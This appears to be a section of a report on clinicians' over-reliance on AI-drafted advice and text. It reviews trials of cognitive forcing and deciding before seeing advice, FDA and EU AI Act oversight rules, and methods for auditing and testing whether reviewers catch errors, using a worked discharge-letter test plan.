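Hospitals could teach staff to question their first impressions instead of building a step into the software. Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues tested such training in *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014). Of 191 medical students on an emergency medicine placement, 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on cognitive forcing and 46 did not.

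The students later worked through six computer-based cases. Some had a second diagnosis that a student would miss by stopping at the first. In those cases, 52% of trained students and 48% of the others looked for it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If we count each student once, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 points worse with training to 21 points better, so the trial found no benefit but could not rule out a useful one.

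The trial involved no AI, and the test did not make students apply what they had learned, so they had to remember the strategy and recognise when to use it. Buçinca and colleagues cite research suggesting that interventions at the moment of decision work better than earlier education. The 2014 trial is therefore evidence against relying on a seminar, but it provides little evidence about software that withholds advice until a physician has answered.

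Training has sometimes helped. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals trained to recognise reasoning errors made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. The training covered one diagnosis, which may have made it easier to apply than general advice about bias.

### What a pause costs when time is short

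The main objection to cognitive forcing is that it takes time in every case, even when the advice is right. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured this delay in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Members of the US public prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following rules on the screen. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a workable but inferior one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%.

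In the larger of two experiments, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, some of them with countdown timers. The scores below give half credit for choosing the inferior medicine. Over-reliance means choosing the AI's suggestion when it was inferior or wrong.

| Condition | Time per alien | Over-reliance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, advice shown immediately | 76 seconds | 41% | 77% |
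| No timer, decide first | 79 seconds | 36% | 79% |
| Timer, advice shown immediately | 41 seconds | 59% | 74% |
| Timer, decide first | 55 seconds | 44% | 76% |

Without timers, deciding before seeing the advice made no clear difference. With timers, deciding first lowered over-reliance by 15 percentage points but added 14 seconds per alien, and average scores were similar. At these speeds, someone who saw the advice immediately would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes, while someone who decided first would treat about 22. In a crowded emergency department, the longer wait for patients would matter as well as the drop in over-reliance.

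We can use these figures to estimate how much time it takes to prevent one error. Suppose AI advice is wrong in one case in 20, and deciding first lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 59% to 44%. Deciding first would then prevent one accepted error in about 133 cases (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.0075). At 14 seconds per case, preventing each error would take about 31 minutes. Clinicians may behave differently from people treating imaginary aliens, so a hospital would need its own figures.

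For discharge letters, preventing a wrong dose of a blood thinner is worth 31 minutes of staff time. Each letter can usually wait 14 seconds without affecting the patient. In a resuscitation, however, the pause would affect the patient by delaying treatment, and 132 of 133 patients would gain nothing from it. The person typing a first answer would also have to look away from the patient, whose condition could change before the advice appeared.

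In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US ambulance clinicians about AI and found that workflow disruption was among the main concerns. The paper also describes a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics under high stress still did well-practised checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A check during an emergency should therefore probably be part of a routine staff already practise, such as repeating a drug's name and dose aloud. An unfamiliar on-screen window would demand attention when staff have least to spare.

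The effect of time pressure may also depend on when it occurs. Hou and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on AI when they had little time to study the problem beforehand, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time to consider its advice. But Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which shortening the time to reconsider an initial answer usually reduced reliance on AI. Perhaps people who were short of time kept their first answer. If so, the time pressure would protect correct answers from wrong advice, but would also stop good advice from correcting mistakes.

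### Adding friction only when behaviour suggests over-reliance

Software could avoid slowing everyone down by adding a check only when someone appears to be accepting text carelessly. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people recruited from two universities. Participants used an LLM to solve quizzes, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in its answers and counted how many remained in participants' work.

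People who kept more of the LLM's errors tended to skip the task instructions at the start, copy and paste whole sections repeatedly, and return often to its answers. Those who kept fewer read the task carefully and edited the text they pasted. Some people hesitated over an answer and asked the LLM a follow-up question, but still accepted the error. Software should therefore not treat a follow-up question as proof that someone has checked the answer.

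Only parts of the proposal have evidence behind them:

| Part of the proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Behaviour is linked to over-reliance | Found by Liu and colleagues in recorded sessions |
| People who over-rely early tend to do so later | Found by Swaroop and colleagues in both experiments |
| Slowing these people down helps them | Exploratory result in Swaroop and colleagues' larger experiment |
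| Software can detect over-reliance live and add a check in time | Not tested in either study |
| The added checks prevent errors in safety-critical work | Not tested in either study |

The exploratory result came from participants who solved timed puzzles and received different kinds of help on different puzzles. Among the half who over-relied most, deciding first was associated with a rise in accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The other half were about equally accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice immediately. This supports slowing only some people down, but the researchers sorted participants after the experiment and did not test software that adapted to them as they worked.

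Copying would be a poor trigger for a check in a hospital, because clinicians copy so much text into their notes that the checks would interrupt them constantly. Signing a 300-word draft four seconds after opening it is a stronger sign that the clinician has not read it all, since reading it at 240 words a minute would take 75 seconds. But slow signing does not prove that someone has checked the draft, because a physician may have left it open during a phone call.

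### Matching the check to the task

A simpler approach is to decide in advance how much checking each task needs. Suppose Mr Reed's hospital uses AI at three points in his care. The example below assigns a level of checking to each, based on urgency and possible harm. No trial has tested this scheme.

| Task | Time to act | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr Reed has no pulse, and the AI suggests a drug | Seconds | Death from a wrong drug or a delay | **Light:** the suggestion appears immediately, and the person giving the drug repeats its name and dose aloud |
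| He is breathless but stable, and the AI lists possible diagnoses | Minutes | A missed clot in his lungs | **Medium:** the physician enters a likely diagnosis and one danger to rule out, then sees the list |
| He is ready to go home, and the AI has drafted his discharge letter | An hour or more | Wrong instructions for his blood thinner | **Heavy:** the physician types the drug, dose and restart date from the medication record and confirms the reaction to contrast dye before signing |

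A mistake could do serious harm in all three tasks, so how heavy the check can be depends on the time available. The light check might take three seconds, the medium one 20 seconds and the heavy one two minutes. A draft reply about parking would also need only a light check, because a mistake in it would do little harm.

The medium check needs a skip option. If Mr Reed suddenly gets worse, the physician should be able to see the AI's list with one click. The hospital could record how often people use this option, since frequent skipping may mean the check takes too long or appears in the wrong cases.

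Time-consuming checks have to be selective. A two-minute check would take a physician who signs 20 discharge letters a day 40 minutes if it applied to all of them, but only ten minutes if it applied to the five that changed a high-risk medicine. In a chemical plant, an operator might use a quick check during a gas leak, such as repeating a valve number aloud before closing the valve. The person signing an AI-drafted handover at the end of the shift could do a longer one, confirming the position of each safety valve against the control system.

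## What regulators ask for and how to test a workflow

Regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to address over-reliance. As of December 2026, their texts deal mainly with what a reviewer must be able to do. Each workplace still has to find out for itself whether its reviewers catch errors in practice.

### Urgency and review in the US guidance

In the United States, software that helps clinicians make decisions can count as a medical device, which brings it under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria:

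1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports clinicians' decisions by offering recommendations.
4. It lets clinicians review the basis of each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these criteria, though the guidance is not legally binding. Under the fourth criterion, FDA describes automation bias much as researchers do, including errors of commission and omission. It adds that the bias increases when people must act urgently, because they lack time to consider other information. FDA therefore considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions not to meet this criterion. Such software is still legal, but FDA regulates it as a device.

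Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials, show where urgency makes the difference:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart and circulation problems | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
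| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate action |

The FDA therefore considers how much time clinicians have for review, but only to decide which software to regulate. Software for less urgent decisions can avoid device regulation if clinicians are able to review its reasoning, even if they never do. Many clinicians may not review it, since most participants in the experiment on links never opened a link.

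FDA recommends plain language, with the information most relevant to the decision first and more detail available as appropriate. It warns against information overload and wants the software to point out missing or unexpected data, much as a "not recorded" field does. The agency sets no word limit or reading time, and expects usability testing only "in some cases".

FDA also asks for a lot of background material, including the method, the data behind it and validation results. In one of its examples, a tool that ranks treatments for depression fails the fourth criterion partly because users can't get the full reports of the studies it relies on. A developer would have to keep the top of the screen short and link to the rest.

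### What the 2026 revision changed

FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, compares it with the 2022 version. In 2022, FDA excluded time-critical software under the third criterion, which critics said had no basis in the law. FDA now excludes it under the fourth, with the same practical result. The January correction removed leftover references to time-critical decisions, according to the revision history in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). FDA still has not defined "time-critical", so a developer can't be sure how it would treat a tool that suggests diagnoses for a breathless but stable patient.

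The revision also relaxed the 2022 version's requirement that software give a list of options. FDA now does not intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares clinicians from reading implausible options that a developer added to satisfy the rule. But clinicians may anchor more strongly on a single answer than on a list, and FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that no other option is appropriate.

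In a new example in the guidance, software may turn a radiologist's written findings into a proposed report summary with a specific diagnosis, provided that it does not analyse the image itself and a clinician reviews, revises and finalises the text. The clinician's review is therefore the main safeguard. Covington notes that FDA has previously treated some documentation software as administrative support, but that the agency's position on the full range of such tools remains unclear. The guidance also does not address chatbots for clinicians.

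### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's current rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable these people "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

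Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act. They find three weaknesses in the rule. It requires awareness of the bias but does not require anyone to reduce it. It places the duty on the provider, although the hospital or plant controls some of the causes, such as working conditions. It is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone over-relied on a system requires knowing the right answer, which is often impossible. The trial in Pakistan supports their point about awareness, because faulty advice still affected physicians who had taken an AI course.

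Article 14's only reference to format is a general call for suitable interface tools, and it does not mention length or reading time. It prescribes an exact check for one use, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. It sets no comparable procedure for checking a drug dose in an AI-drafted letter.

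The rule does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

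The same amendment narrows what counts as a "safety component", a category that can make an AI system high-risk. A system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software intended only to assist users or make a service more efficient does not qualify. An AI tool for shift handovers that is sold only to save time might therefore fall outside this category, even if a handover mistake could injure someone. Industrial machinery will get its own version of the high-risk requirements, also due by 2 August 2028.

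### European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is preparing separate rules for aircraft and air traffic. Article 14 will influence them indirectly, because the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains.

EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, with guidance on human factors, ethics and the assurance of AI systems, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). According to Unmanned Airspace, it planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) also drafted a third edition of its technical guidance. The second edition covered AI that assists or cooperates with people, and the draft adds more advanced automation, where the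 user may be remote or absent.

The second edition of EASA's guidance separates explanations used in development and after operations from *operational explainability*, which it places in the chapter on human factors. An EASA presentation on the 2025 proposal also moves over-reliance into the human-factors part. Separating the two kinds of explanation makes sense because readers need different amounts of detail at different times. An investigator can study several pages on why a cockpit assistant recommended a certain airport, but a pilot with a fuel leak needs the recommendation and perhaps one reason, with the rest available once the aircraft is under control.

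In September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented the 2025 document and the third edition as proposals, so they do not yet bind designers to any particular length, format or timing for the text a pilot sees.

### Comparing drafts with signed text

Hospitals can start by comparing AI drafts with the versions that clinicians sign. Published evaluations rarely do this. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) examined six evaluations of AI scribes in real use. Five systematically measured efficiency, but none reported a structured comparison of AI notes with human ones, and none assessed the effect on clinicians' reasoning. One rollout at Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, reportedly saved more than 7,000 physicians nearly 16,000 hours in ten weeks. That is about 14 minutes per physician per week, but it doesn't measure the errors left in the notes.

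For an audit, the hospital has to save each draft before anyone edits it. Two reviewers then compare the draft and the signed text with the patient's record, or with a recording of the visit if the software is a scribe. They count the errors that the clinician corrected, left in place or introduced. They should list the important facts in the source before reading either version, so that they notice any omissions.

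The residual error rate is not enough to compare two products, as this invented example shows:

| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 200 drafts | 60 | 20 |
| Errors left after review | 21 | 10 |
| Residual error rate | 35% | 50% |
| Errors introduced by clinicians | 4 | 4 |
| Errors in the 200 signed texts | 25 | 14 |

Clinicians miss a larger share of Product B's errors, but far fewer errors remain in its signed texts. A hospital should track both the share missed, which measures how well clinicians review the text, and the number remaining, which is what reaches the next reader.

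For AI scribes, Ekstrom suggests checking each step of the software separately. Reviewers would check first for misheard words, broken down by language and accent, then for statements attributed to the wrong speaker, and then for missing clinical facts. This would help a hospital find where an error began. Ekstrom also recommends that hospitals register their evaluation plans before a rollout, which would make it harder to report only the favourable results.

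### Planting known errors

An audit can count only the errors that its reviewers find. In a simulation, the testers plant the errors and so know where each one is, which also avoids the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe. Biro and colleagues ran such a simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients. Planted errors must stay in invented records, because one in a real chart could harm someone.

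A good test also needs sound drafts, to show whether participants delete correct information, and some cases without AI, to show which mistakes people would have made anyway. Each patient's case should be tested with a sound draft, a faulty draft and no draft, with different participants seeing each version. Otherwise, an unusually easy case could make one version look safer than it is.

At realistic error rates, such tests require a lot of reviewing. If one draft in 50 is faulty, participants have to review 1,000 drafts to encounter 20 errors. Testers usually have to plant errors more often than they would occur, which may make participants more suspicious than usual. Participants who know they are being tested may also read more carefully and catch a larger share of errors than they would on the ward.

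### Time to a correct decision

Average decision time can make a harmful tool look efficient, because people who accept a wrong answer often decide quickly. Testers can instead measure how many people have reached the correct decision by a given time.

Before testing an AI tool, a hospital should choose the deadline for a correct decision, based on how soon patients with that condition need treatment, because the deadline can change the result. Suppose ten physicians use AI advice on a case. Seven make the right decision within four minutes and the other three settle on a wrong one. Of ten physicians without AI, five are right within four minutes and nine within eight. The AI helps if the patient needs treatment within four minutes, but does harm if the patient can wait eight.

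### Testing people and AI together

An AI system and a clinician may each perform well alone but badly together. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a method called *Joint Activity Testing*, which measures how people perform when the AI is good, mediocre and poor.

Researchers asked 450 nursing students and 12 nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Participants worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or with both. The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases.

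Participants did 53–67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96–120% worse when they were most misleading. On this measure, a fall of 100% means the ratings no longer separated emergencies from other cases. At 120%, participants were more worried about patients who were not in danger than about those who were. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference.

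Nearly all the participants were students, and the AI produced percentages and short notes instead of paragraphs, so the figures may not apply to experienced nurses reading LLM text. The researchers also developed the method they recommend. But the results show why an average is a poor summary. If accurate advice improved performance by 60% in 95 cases and misleading advice worsened it by 110% in the other five, the average would be a gain of 51.5%. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that the tool could reverse a nurse's judgement.

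The workload has to be realistic too. Emergency physicians face frequent interruptions, so a test in a quiet room with one case at a time would probably underestimate their errors. Testers should repeat the test some months after launch, when reviewers may be less watchful. AHRQ warns that clinicians may lose skills they no longer practise, and may remember less about a patient if they did not write the note themselves, which would make errors in the draft harder to spot.

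### A worked test plan

Suppose Mr Reed's hospital wants to use AI drafts for discharge letters. It could run a simulation, followed by a limited pilot with real patients:

| | Simulation | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample** | 40 physicians, each with 20 invented patients: 10 with an AI draft and 10 without | 200 signed letters that began as AI drafts, chosen at random |
| **Errors** | 2 of each physician's 10 drafts contain a serious planted error, 80 in total | None planted; two reviewers compare draft, letter and record |
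| **Workload** | Two hours, with an interruption every five minutes | Ordinary shifts |
| **Main measure** | Share of planted errors corrected | Serious errors per 100 signed letters |
| **Other measures** | Correct letters finished within six minutes; correct facts removed | Residual error rate; errors introduced; time per letter |
| **Rule** | Start the pilot only if physicians correct at least 60 of the 80 errors | Pause at the sixth serious error, or at once if an error harms a patient |

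The 80 planted errors could be 20 each of unsupported additions, left-out facts, wrongly expanded abbreviations and wrong doses or dates. One error might be the claim that Mr Reed restarted apixaban on 7 March. If physicians corrected 60, the 95% interval for the true correction rate would be about 65% to 83%, or somewhat wider because each physician is tested on two errors. With only 20 errors of each kind, the test could reveal a large weakness, such as physicians missing most wrong expansions, but not small differences between kinds.

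The pass mark depends on how often real drafts are wrong. If an earlier audit found a serious error in 4% of drafts and physicians missed a quarter of those errors, 10 of every 1,000 signed letters would contain a serious error. If they missed two-thirds, as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' experiment did, about 27 would. The hospital should compare these figures with the error rate in letters its physicians write without AI.

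The limit of six assumes that one serious error per 100 letters is acceptable. If that were the true rate, only about 2% of pilots would reach six serious errors by chance. At five per 100, about 94% would reach six, usually well before the reviewers had read all 200 letters. At three per 100, only about 56% would, so passing would not rule out a moderate problem. A larger sample would help, but at 15 minutes per letter, two reviewers would already need a combined 100 hours to read these 200.

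If physicians fail the simulation, the hospital could shorten the drafts, add links or use one of the forced pauses, then test again with new patients, because reusing the same ones would partly measure memory. A chemical plant could adapt this test by putting a wrong valve position in an AI-drafted handover and timing how long operators in a simulator take to find it.

### Whether a signature adds safety

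Critics of human oversight argue that a signature can shift blame without making anyone safer. The vendor can say that a clinician approved the text, and the hospital can discipline that clinician even though the hospital allowed too little time to check it. Johannes Walter, an economist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". Review can increase the risk if managers approve a weaker AI system because they expect reviewers to catch its mistakes.

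This objection is persuasive where nobody measures the review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* discusses Green's proposal to move responsibility from individual reviewers to institutions. An institution would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, subject to democratic review and approval.

An audit lets a hospital measure and improve its review of AI-generated text. In the paediatric emergency trial, for instance, review gave real protection against unsupported additions but little against wrongly expanded abbreviations. A hospital with those results could change how its software handles abbreviations, then audit again to see whether fewer errors remained.

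So far, this reply rests more on reasoning than on results. The trial measured review only once, and none of the six rollouts Ekstrom examined reported a structured comparison that could show improvement over time. An audit also doesn't change who is blamed unless the hospital accepts responsibility for what the audit finds. If physicians miss most of the serious errors under a normal workload, the hospital should change the drafts, allow more time or withdraw the software, because reminding physicians to read more carefully would neither reduce the errors nor change who is blamed for them.
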